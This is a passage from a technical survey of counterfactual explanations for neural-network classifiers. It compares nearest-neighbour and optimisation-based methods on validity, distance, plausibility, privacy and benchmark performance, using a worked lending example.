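Even a tiny rounding error can make a counterfactual invalid, because the closest possible one usually lies right on the decision boundary. The proof covers only the constraints, so it's still worth running the actual network on the result. A small safety margin in the last constraint also helps.

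#### Using a neighbour as the starting bound

Branch and bound can't discard anything until it has a valid point, and the nearest neighbour provides one before the solver starts. For the refused applicant, that point is C, at distance 0.35, so the solver can immediately discard any group whose lower bound is 0.35 or more. If the solver runs out of time, the program can still return C with the best lower bound so far, and the lender can use that bound to see how much closer a valid point could be.

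The neighbour's distance also narrows the range of inputs the solver must consider. If the total change is at most 0.35, the income score must be between 0.05 and 0.75. Suppose a unit in a larger network computes max(0, x₁ − 0.8), where x₁ is the income score. If income scores range from 0 to 1, this unit may be on or off, so the solver needs a binary variable for it. If they only go up to 0.75, the unit is always off and the solver can replace it with zero. Each ReLU removed this way halves the number of on/off combinations.

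Good limits are harder to find for units deeper in the network, because combining the highest and lowest values from the previous layer can give very loose ones. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example with two inputs that each lie between −1 and 2. One unit adds the inputs, another adds their negatives, and the output is the sum of the two units. The output is always zero, but the simple method gives limits of −6 and 6. Mohammadi and colleagues get tighter limits by replacing each ReLU with a few straight lines that enclose it, then solving two small linear problems per unit.

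### From hours to seconds

Some of the first exact searches for neural networks used logic solvers instead. MACE, which Karimi and colleagues compared with the nearest stored example, writes the network as a logical formula and repeatedly uses a solver to check whether any valid point exists within a given distance. If one exists, MACE tries a smaller distance. Otherwise, it tries a larger one.

If the search for the refused applicant starts with a range from 0 to 1, the answers would be yes at 0.5, no at 0.25, yes at 0.375, yes at 0.3125 and no at 0.28125. After these five questions, the minimum distance must lie between 0.28125 and 0.3125. Every "no" proves that no counterfactual lies within that distance. Each question halves the range, so an accuracy of 0.001 takes ten questions.

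MACE's upper limit starts at 1, the largest distance possible under its measure. It could start at the neighbour's distance instead. If that distance is 0.03, five questions are enough. This would probably save less than half the time, though, because questions close to the true minimum tend to be the hardest.

These questions took a very long time to answer. The table gives Karimi and colleagues' average times for a network with two hidden layers of ten units, using L1 distance and an accuracy of 0.001:

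| Dataset | MACE | Nearest stored example |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3 minutes | 0.45 seconds |
| Credit | 55 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Adult | 9.5 hours | 6.6 seconds |

A year after MACE, Mohammadi and colleagues used mixed-integer programming instead and cut the running time considerably. One of their methods minimises the distance directly. Another looks for a valid point within a very small distance, doubles that distance until it finds one, and then narrows the range. Searching within small distances keeps the bounds on each network unit tight.

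On networks with two layers of ten units, the direct method was faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. It also explained all 500 queries on Adult, while DiCE failed on two. (They switched off DiCE's diversity term for this comparison, since they wanted only one answer.)

The advantage in running time shrank as the networks grew, and on the larger datasets DiCE became faster. Rounding errors also began to cause failures. In theory, both exact methods should always return a valid counterfactual, and they did in tests with increasingly deep networks on Credit and Adult. In the same tests on COMPAS, the direct method succeeded for 99.1% of queries on average and the doubling method for only 93.7%, below DiCE's 96.4%.

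### Why no method is always fast

Better solvers will not remove all of this difficulty. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One such property is whether any input within a given distance of the query gets a different class. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

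The lender can show that a valid point exists within 0.35 of the applicant just by presenting C and running the network on it once. Showing that none exists within 0.29 is harder, because it means ruling out infinitely many points. Nearest-neighbour search can be both fast and guaranteed valid because it only has to find a valid point, not prove that there is no closer one.

Finding an approximate minimum is also hard. Artelt and colleagues report that, if P ≠ NP, any method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the network can return a counterfactual at roughly ln n times the smallest L1 distance, or farther, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that is about seven times the smallest distance. They also prove that, for Wachter's formula with discrete inputs, no such method can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest one.

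These results are about worst-case networks. Real networks may be much easier, and the solvers' success on small networks suggests that they often are, but nobody can guarantee in advance that an exact search will finish in time.

### Guarantees for more than one point

Proving that one point is valid does not prove that nearby points are valid. If the applicant lowers her debt score to 0.4 and her income score then falls from 0.4 to 0.39, the network refuses her again. Ignatiev and colleagues address this by sorting the features into three groups: those that change, those that must stay as they are, and those that can take any value without reversing the new decision.

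In their earlier example, the classifier outputs 1 if the first two of three yes/no features are on or if the third is on, and the query is (1, 0, 0). One explanation is to switch on the second feature and leave the first on, in which case the third doesn't matter. Another is to switch on the third, which is strongly valid in Amgoud and Cooper's sense because neither of the other features has to stay fixed.

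Their method finds the groups in two passes:

1. Allow every feature to change. Then take the features one at a time and ask a solver whether the target class is still reachable if this one keeps the query's value. If it is, leave the feature unchanged from then on.
2. Take the valid point from the first pass and hold all its features fixed. Then go through the unchanged features and ask whether the network would assign the target class for every possible value of this one. If so, set it free.

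For the refused applicant, the solver first checks whether the network could approve her with an income score of 0.4. It could if her debt score were low enough, so income stays unchanged. Debt must then change, because the network refuses her with both scores as they are. Suppose the solver finds the point (0.4, 0.2). In the second pass, income can't be left free to vary, because the network would refuse someone with an income score of 0.1 and a debt score of 0.2. The explanation is therefore to lower the debt score to 0.2 and keep the income score at 0.4.

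An optional step between the passes moves the changed features farther past the boundary. This would lower the debt score to 0, where the network approves the applicant whatever her income, so income becomes free to vary. The change is larger, though, because her debt score has to fall by 0.7, when 0.3 would have been enough for a single valid point.

The method guarantees only that no change on its list could be dropped while the rest of the query stays the same. It doesn't guarantee the fewest changes, and a different order of questions can lead to a different list. It also doesn't look for the closest counterfactual, because it doesn't use a distance.

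#### The test on 21 datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. The table shows the results for ReLU networks next to those of three methods that return a single point. Growing Spheres samples random points at increasing distances from the query until the classifier assigns one a different class.

| Method | Verified counterfactuals | Features changed (average) | Seconds per query (average) |
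|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.16 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.55 |
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| Formal method | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.31 |

The formal method finished on every query and gave the strongest guarantee in the shortest average time. MACE took hours, but it also had to minimise distance.

However, the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 weights and biases. Their running times are a poor guide to those of larger networks.

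DiCE's perfect result came from its random-sampling mode, so it doesn't show how well the gradient search described above works. For Wachter's method, the researchers used a Python library's version with a target score of 1. They counted a point as verified only if it also lay within the range of values seen in the data, so some of the 398 failures may have been in the right class but outside that range. Nearly half of the failures came from one dataset, threeOf9, where the method succeeded on only 10 of 200 queries. It never failed on 13 of the 21 datasets.

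They ran the same test on ensembles of decision trees, where the library's version of Wachter's method started from stored examples that the model already assigned to the target class. It still failed on 294 queries, although returning the starting example unchanged would have given a valid answer every time.

#### Extending other methods' answers

The second pass works for any valid point, wherever it came from. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore ran it on the verified counterfactuals from the other three methods. Here it considers every feature, including those that the counterfactual changed. These are the results for ReLU networks, with the optional step included for the formal method:

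| Source of the counterfactual | Features free to vary (average) | Guarantee covers only the point itself | At least one change turns out to be unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal method | 22.2% | 11.8% | never |
| DiCE | 22.1% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 8.6% | 37.8% | 6.1% |
| Wachter | 19.7% | 7.5% | 82.6% |

The last column counts cases in which the pass frees a feature that the counterfactual had changed. A freed feature can take any value, including its original one, so the change was unnecessary. For example, the counterfactual (0.3, 0) lowers both the refused applicant's income and her debt, but the network would approve her with no debt at any income. More than four in five of Wachter's counterfactuals contained at least one such change.

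The first two columns show how far the guarantees extend. Even with the formal method, fewer than a quarter of the features are free on average, so most of the applicant's details must stay unchanged for the guarantee to hold. In about one in eight cases, the guarantee covers only the single point. For tree ensembles, the formal method leaves 58.3% of features free, partly because many of these models do not use every feature.

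Ignatiev and colleagues didn't test nearest-neighbour counterfactuals, but the same pass would work on them. The neighbour is a real person who usually differs from the applicant in many features, and the pass would show which of those differences the decision depends on. The applicant could keep her own values for the other features, and the solver's proof would guarantee that the network approves her.

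## What is gained and lost by showing a real training example?

The main argument for showing a stored example is that it is plausible. C had an income score of 0.6 and a debt score of 0.55, so the two can occur together. This matters more when there are many features, because real data follow rules that nobody has written down, such as the link between income and tax. A stored example already follows all of these rules, while an optimiser follows only the ones it has been given as constraints.

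With very many features, an optimised point can also be an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that people see no difference although the network changes its decision. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that such an input is valid and close to the query, the only two conditions in the standard definition. Suppose a network multiplies each of 784 pixel values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that increases the total raises it by about 1.2 (784 × 0.05 × 0.03). That can raise a score from 0.36 to 0.64 without visibly changing the image. With only ten features, the same small changes would raise the total by 0.015.

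The nearest-neighbour search can't return an input like this unless it is already in the data. But this also means that an auditor who wants to know how the network treats unusual inputs can't use the search to find this weakness.

### When a real record is a poor example

The argument depends on the record being correct. Suppose a past applicant earned £23,000 and a clerk typed £32,000. Dividing by £50,000, as before, gives an income score of 0.64 instead of 0.46. If this person's debt score was 0.6, the network approves the mistyped record, which is at distance 0.34 from the refused applicant. C is farther away, at 0.35, so the search returns the mistyped record, and this result is valid even though nobody had those scores.

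A correct record can also be very unusual. If the nearest approved applicant has no job and has just won the lottery, the explanation is true but tells most people little. C is a real person with ordinary scores, but C defaulted. NICE's extra requirement excludes C and leaves B, who repaid. One repaid loan is weak evidence that people with B's scores are safe borrowers, because B would probably have repaid even if one in ten of them default.

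A real example also does not show that the applicant could make the required changes. Poyiadzi and colleagues mention low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary, which may be hard unless they first gain new skills. The lender may well have a record of someone with the higher salary, but that person may never have been in the applicant's position.

### Connections to the data

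Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, were worried about counterfactuals from regions where the classifier has to extrapolate from its training data. One of their examples is a random forest of only three decision trees, which vote on the class. It classified 98% of held-out points correctly, but assigned one small pocket of the input space to a class that had no training examples there. A counterfactual from this pocket would be valid, but only because of an accident of training.

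A counterfactual is called justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without leaving the target class. A program can't check every point on a path, so it approximates the path with a chain of sampled points, each close to the next and all in the target class.

They tested how common unjustified points are near a query, searching outwards as far as the nearest correctly classified example of another class. At least one such point was nearby for between 29% of queries, for one of two classifiers trained on Boston housing data, and 81%, on recidivism data. They then ran three search methods on the queries most at risk. On the housing and recidivism data, 84% to 100% of the counterfactuals were justified, compared with 63% on a small dataset of iris flowers. So unjustified points were common, but the searches usually didn't return them. None of the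 classifiers was a neural network, so the figures for networks could be quite different.

A correctly classified stored example is always justified, because it is connected to itself. Laugel and colleagues therefore recommended using training examples until better methods were available. C is misclassified, but it is also justified, because the straight line from C to B stays within the approved region. Every point this network approves is justified, because the approved region is in one piece. This includes a point with an income score of 50 and a debt score of 49, so being justified is a much weaker condition than being plausible.

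#### Paths through dense data

FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, instead looks for a path from the query through stored examples. To favour steps where there are plenty of data, one version sets the cost of a step at

length × −log(density at the midpoint).

Suppose density runs from 0 to 1. A single step of 0.35 through a sparse area with density 0.05 has a weight of 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.05. Three steps of 0.2 through an area with density 0.5 make a longer route, but their total weight is only 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42. FACE returns the candidate whose path has the lowest total weight, which may not be the nearest one.

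FACE takes far more memory than the plain search. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a widely used implementation that stores an entry for every pair of examples, or ten billion entries for 100,000 people. The researchers who used it kept only a sample of the data. Sampling can remove candidates, so FACE may find nothing even when the full data contains a suitable person.

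Later methods also use a path but find it differently. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) takes a known counterfactual, which could be the nearest neighbour, and builds a path towards it in steps, checking the density along each one. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) combines path planning with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the features depend on each other.

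However, dense data along a path do not show that anyone has ever moved along it, because each example on a FACE path is usually a different person, recorded once. The data may include many 30-year-old tenants and many 30-year-old homeowners with similar incomes, but this does not show how easily a tenant can buy a home. To find out, the lender would need records of the same people over time.

### How researchers measure plausibility

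The simplest measure is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest stored example. Every stored example scores a perfect zero, even the mistyped one, because it is its own nearest example. If the measure averages the distances to the five nearest examples, one of those distances is still zero. A fairer test leaves the returned example out of the comparison, or measures distances to data that the search didn't use.

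Another common measure is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the definition in terms of a chosen number of neighbours, k:

1. Find the point's k nearest stored examples.
2. For each of them, take either its distance from the point or its distance from its own k-th nearest example, whichever is larger.
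3. Average these distances. The point's local density is 1 divided by the average.
4. Divide the average local density of the k neighbours by the point's own.

A result of 1 or less means the point fits in with its neighbours, and a higher result means it is more isolated than they are.

With k = 2 and L1 distance, D's nearest examples are B, at 0.45, and C, at 0.65. Each distance is larger than that neighbour's distance to its own second-nearest example, so the calculation uses both unchanged. Their average is 0.55, and D's density is the reciprocal, 1.82. The same calculation gives 3.64 for B and 2.86 for C, an average of 3.25. D's LOF is therefore 3.25/1.82, or 1.79.

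The table compares C and D with two constructed points, both at the smallest possible distance from the refused applicant:

| Point | Distance from the applicant | Distance to the nearest stored example | The same, leaving out the point itself | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (0.6, 0.55) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.27 |
| D (0.9, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| Constructed (0.55, 0.55) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
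| Constructed (0.4, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.14 |

Four records are far too few for a serious estimate, but they show that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. By distance to the nearest stored example, the two real people get the best possible score, zero. By LOF, (0.55, 0.55) is the most plausible of the four and D the least, even though D is a real person who repaid a loan.

LOF can also favour stored examples, though less strongly. If the software treats D as a new point and leaves the original record in the file, D counts as one of its own neighbours, and its LOF drops from 1.79 to 1.50.

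#### Learned measures

NICE's plausibility reward uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the autoencoder was trained on the same data that NICE searches, it may have partly memorised those examples and so reconstruct them better than equally ordinary new ones.

Density models estimate how common inputs like the counterfactual are. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump over every training example and adds up the bumps. A stored example sits at the peak of its own bump, which again gives it an advantage, especially when there are many features and the other examples are far away. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the data into a simple bell-shaped cloud, and uses it to compute the density. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses such a flow in a benchmark of 14 methods. The flow is trained on the training data, labelled with the classifier's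 predictions, so that its density estimates can show whether a counterfactual is typical of the target class.

Log-densities also depend on the units. Measuring income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds adds log 1,000, about 6.9, to every log-density. They can therefore be used to rank methods on the same prepared dataset, but a figure of 8.5 means little on its own.

### Making an optimiser stay near the data

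Supporters of optimisation can reply that if plausibility can be measured, it can be made a constraint. Tsiourvas and colleagues add an upper limit on LOF to the mixed-integer program that finds the closest counterfactual. They express this limit using extra integer variables and linear constraints, which become quadratic with Euclidean distance.

In their experiments they set k = 1 and the limit to 1, so the counterfactual must be no farther from its nearest stored example than that example is from its own nearest neighbour. For the lender, (0.55, 0.55) passes because it is 0.05 from C, and C is 0.15 from A. The point (0.4, 0.4) fails because it is 0.30 from A, and A is only 0.15 from its nearest neighbour, C.

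One weakness of this version is that the optimiser can choose a point far from an isolated record, because that record's own nearest neighbour is also far away. D is 0.45 from B, so the condition allows a point such as (1.2, 0.1), which is 0.4 from D and much farther from every other record. One badly mistyped record could have the same effect.

#### Searching only where there are data

The extra constraints make an already hard problem more difficult to solve, so Tsiourvas and colleagues also limit the search to part of the input space. Each on/off pattern of the ReLUs corresponds to one flat-sided region of that space, where the network is linear except for the final logistic function. They search only "live" regions, which contain at least one stored example that the network assigns to the target class. Usually they search only the five live regions whose examples are nearest to the query.

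Within one such region, the points in the target class form a convex set, so the straight line from the optimiser's answer to the region's stored example never leaves the target class. If that example is correctly classified, the answer is justified in the sense of Laugel and colleagues.

The closest possible counterfactual may lie outside the live regions. This may be an advantage for someone who wants plausible answers, because a region with no examples of the target class is a doubtful source of advice.

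#### The test

Tsiourvas and colleagues trained six-layer networks with 50, 100 or 200 neurons per layer on three datasets. For each network, they explained 20 test inputs from the unfavourable class. They then checked the counterfactuals with a standard LOF test, whose default is 20 neighbours instead of one. The results on Adult, in order of network size, were:

| Method | Outliers | Average L2 distance | Average seconds |
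|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 30%, 20%, 15% | 0.50, 0.57, 0.61 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| DiCE | 70%, 50%, 65% | 0.91, 0.85, 0.71 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Live regions | 35%, 25%, 20% | 0.36, 0.45, 0.48 | 0.7, 5.7, 14.9 |
| Live regions with LOF limit | 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.44, 0.51, 0.54 | 0.8, 6.0, 20.2 |

Although the nearest neighbours were all real people, the test flagged 15% to 30% of them as outliers. The method with the LOF limit produced fewer outliers and closer counterfactuals. But with 20 queries, 30% and 20% are only six and four outliers, so the difference in plausibility could easily be chance.

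On the other two datasets, the test flagged no counterfactuals from either method. On the German credit data, the optimised counterfactuals were much closer than the neighbours, with average distances of 0.62 to 0.78 against 1.18 to 1.35. On the home-loan data, they were slightly closer for the smallest network but farther away for the other two. For the largest network, they averaged 0.67 against 0.59 for the neighbours. The solver probably stopped short of the best point for some queries, because a stored example always satisfies the condition with k = 1, so the best allowed point can't be farther away than the neighbour.

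This is good evidence that an optimised counterfactual can be as plausible as a real one, at least by LOF, and often closer to the input. It takes longer to compute, and the lender still needs the stored data because both the live regions and the LOF limit depend on it.

### Whose record is it?

C has not agreed to let the lender show C's income and debts to a stranger, and leaving out C's name may not conceal C's identity. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) describes an "explanation linkage attack", in which someone combines a counterfactual with public information to work out whose record it is.

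Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, illustrates the privacy risk with Lisa, a single 21-year-old woman in Brussels who earns $50,000 and has been refused credit. According to the explanation she receives, she would have got it if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman in the lender's data who lives in Antwerp. If Lisa knows who is in the data and their ages and cities, she can work out that Fiona is single and earns $60,000.

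Details such as age, sex and city are called quasi-identifiers because others may know them and together they can identify someone. In the datasets Goethals used, the combination of chosen quasi-identifiers was unique for about 3% of people in Adult but 84% in the German credit data.

One remedy is to remove from the candidate set anyone who shares their quasi-identifiers with fewer than, say, nine other people. The search stays sound because this only removes candidates. About 85% of people in the Adult data would remain, but nobody in the German data would, so the search there would never return anything.

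#### Showing a range

Goethals and colleagues instead replace exact quasi-identifiers with ranges until each explanation fits at least k people in the training data, a property called k-anonymity. Their program starts from the nearest neighbour and widens its values to include similar people from the target class. For Lisa, the program combines Fiona with Gina, who is 27, and the explanation becomes "3 to 6 years older, living in Antwerp, with an income of $60,000". It also fits Ingrid, who is 26.

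The proof of validity covers only the one point that the network has classified, but a range contains others. In this example, with the other details fixed, the model approves ages 24 and 25 but refuses 26 and 27. Ingrid was refused. Goethals calls the share of combinations in the range that reach the target class "pureness". It is 50% here, so Lisa could follow the advice exactly and be refused again.

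With k = 10, anonymising only the explanations gave an average pureness of 85% to 100% across six datasets. This is clearly better than the 64% to 100% Goethals got by anonymising the whole dataset first and then taking counterfactuals from it, but on the worst dataset about one combination in seven was still wrong. The classifiers were random forests, and pureness was measured on random samples of up to 100 combinations.

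A lender could insist on a pureness of 100%. If a range contains only a few combinations, a program can check this by running the network on all of them, and for a small network a solver could check the whole range. But under this requirement, some queries would have no acceptable range, so coverage would fall. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for sets of counterfactuals. Making them 2-anonymous usually protected sensitive attributes better but left far fewer valid counterfactuals.

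Ranges also don't fully protect private values. Lisa still learns that one of three women earns $60,000. If all three earned that much, she would still know Fiona's income. Goethals adds that members of minority groups tend to be harder to anonymise, so their explanations lose more quality.

#### Private retrieval

Private retrieval deals with a different risk, that the applicant has to reveal her own details to get an explanation. In a simple version, two servers hold the same records and don't compare the requests they receive. To fetch record 3, the applicant asks the first server for the sum of a random selection, such as records 1 and 4. She asks the second for the sum of records 1, 3 and 4. Subtracting the first sum from the second gives record 3, and each server has seen only a random selection.

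*Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) addresses the harder problem of fetching the nearest-neighbour counterfactual when the applicant doesn't know in advance which record she needs. *What If, But Privately* (2025) continues this work. If the servers hold only candidates, the result is a stored example and is as valid as before. But if that example is Fiona's record, Lisa still receives it. The lender may also find it harder to notice someone collecting many records, since it can't see which ones they request.

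#### Would a constructed counterfactual be safer?

Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, counted how many training records exactly match each counterfactual. For a method that returns stored examples, the average was 1.2 on Adult and 3.5 on COMPAS, where many people share the same values. NICE's hybrids averaged 0.8 and 3.0, so copying only some of the neighbour's values still often reproduces somebody's record. On HELOC, which has 23 features, NICE's average was almost zero. The two gradient methods had almost no matches on any dataset.

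Babaei and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who has only a collection of counterfactuals can tell who was in the training data. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three of four datasets, the attack scored between 0.49 and 0.53 against every method. On COMPAS, the smallest dataset, it scored 0.62 against stored examples and 0.69 against a version of Wachter's gradient method. These scores only weakly support their conclusion that methods based on real examples are more vulnerable.

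When the lender shows a customer someone else's record, anyone who knows that the lender returns stored examples and recognises the record as unique to one person knows that this person is in the lender's data, without needing a statistical attack.

Constructed counterfactuals are riskier for the lender itself. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. One attack in their review used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to train a copy that agreed with the original Adult model about 93% of the time. Counterfactuals close to the decision boundary are especially useful for copying a model because they show where the boundary is. A lender that switches to the closest possible counterfactual to protect C may therefore reveal more about its network.

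## How do the two approaches compare in tests?

Methods that start from a stored neighbour almost always find a valid counterfactual, but the best optimisers now do too, and their counterfactuals are closer to the query. In an early benchmark, neighbours were also thousands of times faster to compute, largely because a rule kept the optimisers from using gradients.

### An early test without gradients

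In 2022, Brughmans and colleagues tested NICE on 40 two-class tabular datasets. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset, picked 200 test inputs to explain, and ran ten algorithms on each input. Four were versions of NICE. One returns the nearest neighbour itself, and the other three copy values from it, each with a different reward. The other six algorithms were the What-If Tool's search, Keane and Smyth's method of reusing pairs, SEDC, DiCE, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, and a genetic algorithm called GeCo.

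For each query, they ranked the ten from 1 (best) to 10 on several properties and then averaged the ranks. These are some of the results for neural networks:

| Method | Coverage | Average time | Distance rank | Plausibility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neighbour (NICE) | 100% | 3.7 ms | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| Plain neighbour (What-If Tool) | 100% | 6.1 ms | 5.34 | 3.11 |
| NICE tuned for distance | 100% | 20 ms | 1.72 | 4.15 |
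| Keane and Smyth | 62.7% | 26 ms | 5.34 | 6.66 |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 131 s | 4.85 | 6.61 |
| Prototype method | 76.7% | 19 s | 4.08 | 5.86 |

The ranks don't show how large the differences are. They also mix distance with coverage, because a method that found nothing got the worst rank for that query. DiCE found nothing for 29.9% of queries. At most five of the ten methods could fail on the same query, so a failure should have ranked sixth or worse. DiCE's overall average of 4.85 therefore implies an average of about 4.4 or better where it succeeded. The same calculation gives 3.5 for the prototype method. Both are better than the plain neighbour's average of 5.10, so these optimisers tended to find closer counterfactuals when they found any.

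Copying only some of the neighbour's values more than made up for this. One query was a 52-year-old woman in the Adult data who worked 60 hours a week and had no capital gain. The classifier placed her in the lower income group. Her nearest neighbour was 54, worked 50 hours and had a capital gain of $5,178. The version of NICE tuned for distance copied only the capital gain, which was enough to change the classification. The version tuned for plausibility also copied the age, probably because people with large capital gains tend to be older.

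### DASH, a stronger optimiser

Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, describe a search that combines gradients with simple trial steps and runs the network on many trial points at once. It starts from the query, and each round has four steps:

1. Change one feature at a time. For a number, try several step sizes and both ends of the permitted range. For a category, try every permitted value.
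2. Choose up to 16 promising points that are still in the wrong class, and compute the gradient at each.
3. Treat the network as linear around each of these points, and jump to where the decision boundary would then be. Make similar jumps from the query itself.
4. Remember the closest valid point so far, and take up to 16 promising invalid points into the next round.

The search stops after at most ten rounds. It then bisects between the query and the best valid point, changing only the numerical features.

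The step sizes in the first step come from a limit on how fast the network's output can change with each feature. Before the logistic function, the lender's network computes x₁ − x₂ for non-negative scores, so its output rises by at most 1 per unit of income. The refused applicant is 0.3 short, so a step of 0.3 in income takes her to (0.7, 0.7), which is already the smallest possible distance away. In deeper networks, the limit is usually far too high, which makes the step far too short, so DASH also tries steps up to 32 times as long.

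The jumps in the third step work well because a ReLU network is linear within each region of the input space. If a jump stays within one region, it lands exactly on the decision boundary. If it crosses into another, it may miss, but the search can then use the new region's gradient.

DASH is sound because it returns only points it has tested, but it isn't complete, because it keeps only 16 points per round and can miss a counterfactual that exists.

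### What counts as a success

Pal and colleagues compared DASH with nine other heuristic methods on Adult, COMPAS, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. Their networks had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers of 64 units. They trained three networks for each dataset and depth and explained 50 inputs per network. They repeated this for L1, L2 and L∞ distance, where L∞ is the largest change in any single feature. This makes 9,000 cases, each with a 60-second limit.

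The table shows six of the ten methods. "Best" means the closest valid counterfactual that any of the ten found for that case.

| Method | Valid | Within 5% of the best distance | Median distance, as a multiple of the best | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 1.00 | 0.061 s |
| NICE | 98.9% | 14.6% | 1.49 | 0.023 s |
| DiCE | 94.5% | 8.0% | 1.44 | 0.001 s |
| PGD-bisect | 93.6% | 41.1% | 1.55 | 0.298 s |
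| Wachter | 93.0% | 37.5% | 1.19 | 1.583 s |
| FAB | 33.1% | 32.1% | no valid result | 0.014 s |

PGD-bisect and FAB come from research on adversarial examples. The version of NICE in this test copies values from the neighbour rather than returning the neighbour itself.

The proof that NICE always succeeds assumes that it can copy every value from the nearest neighbour in the target class. NICE scores 98.9% here because Pal and colleagues call a counterfactual valid only if it is also actionable, which rules out copying some values. On Give Me Some Credit, for example, a borrower's age, number of dependants and past late payments must stay the same, and income can't fall. If a borrower has three late payments and her nearest neighbour in the target class has none, NICE can copy the neighbour's higher income but not the clean record, so the network may still put her in her original class.

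In the results by dataset for L1 and L2 distance, NICE reached the target class exactly as often as it returned a permitted counterfactual. It therefore failed by not reaching the target class, as with this borrower, rather than by making forbidden changes. All of its failures were on Give Me Some Credit and COMPAS. In 12 of the roughly 100 cases where NICE failed, an exact solver proved that no permitted change would have worked, so every method failed on those 12.

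This definition strongly affects FAB's results. FAB changed the class in at least 90% of cases on every dataset, but it didn't receive the rules about permitted changes, and only a third of its answers satisfied them. Those that did were nearly always within 5% of the best distance. FAB would rate much higher than it does in this table for someone who only wanted to know where the network's boundary lies.

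In CEL, their July 2026 benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, Furman and colleagues define validity more loosely, as the share of generated counterfactuals that reach the target class. They report perfect validity for most methods that explain single inputs, on all the classification datasets they discuss. The exceptions they name, CADEX and a method by Artelt and Hammer, are both optimisation methods.

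Only one of those single-input methods uses neighbours. It is called SACE, and they attribute it to Keane and Smyth. They did not test the plain nearest neighbour. (CEL does contain something called NICE, but this is a normalising flow and has nothing to do with the method of Brughmans and colleagues.)

In the 2022 benchmark, Keane and Smyth's method found a counterfactual for only 62.7% of queries. The two results may not conflict, because a method can fail to find counterfactuals for some queries even if all the ones it does find are valid.

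Across these tests, neighbour methods that can copy every value are the most reliable, but their lead over gradient methods is smaller than it looked in 2022. DiCE's success rate rose from 70.1% in the first benchmark to 94.5% in the DASH test, even though the DASH test also required actionability. The datasets and code changed too, so the increase may not be due entirely to gradients. Wachter's method still fails in 7% of cases, and it was the least reliable method in the neural network tests by Ignatiev and colleagues and by Leofante and colleagues.

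### Distance

NICE ranked best on distance in the 2022 benchmark, but in the DASH test it came within 5% of the best distance in only 14.6% of cases. The main reason is probably stronger competition. The 2022 benchmark had no optimiser like DASH, and the optimisers it included often failed, which raised NICE's rank. Against DiCE with gradients, NICE is about level, with median distances of 1.49 and 1.44 times the best.

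NICE is less likely than the gradient methods to return an extremely distant counterfactual. With failures counted as infinitely distant, its counterfactual was less than ten times as far from the input as the best one in 95.1% of cases, compared with 90.4% for DiCE and 86.1% for Wachter's method.

DASH helps to set the standard here, because "best" includes its own results. A fairer test uses the exact solvers, which found and proved the smallest L1 distance in 1,071 cases with up to eight layers. DASH came within 5% of that minimum in 99.0% of them and NICE in 21.3%. The table gives median distances as multiples of the proven minimum:

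| Dataset | Cases | DASH | NICE | DiCE | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 313 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 413 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| HELOC | 158 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Adult | 187 | 1.00 | 5.69 | 2.03 | 2.57 |

On the first two datasets, NICE finds counterfactuals that are nearly as close to the input as possible. This is a clear improvement on plain nearest neighbours, which were 1.5 to 3.8 times as far away as the exact optima in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

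The poor result on Adult comes partly from the distance measure. This dataset has many categories, and the test turns each one into yes/no columns, so a change of occupation adds 2 to the L1 distance instead of the 1 in NICE's own measure. With eight-layer networks, the median distance on Adult was 2.57 for NICE and 0.69 for DASH. NICE's typical counterfactual probably changes one category. Counting that change as 1 would reduce its distance to about 1.6, still more than twice DASH's.

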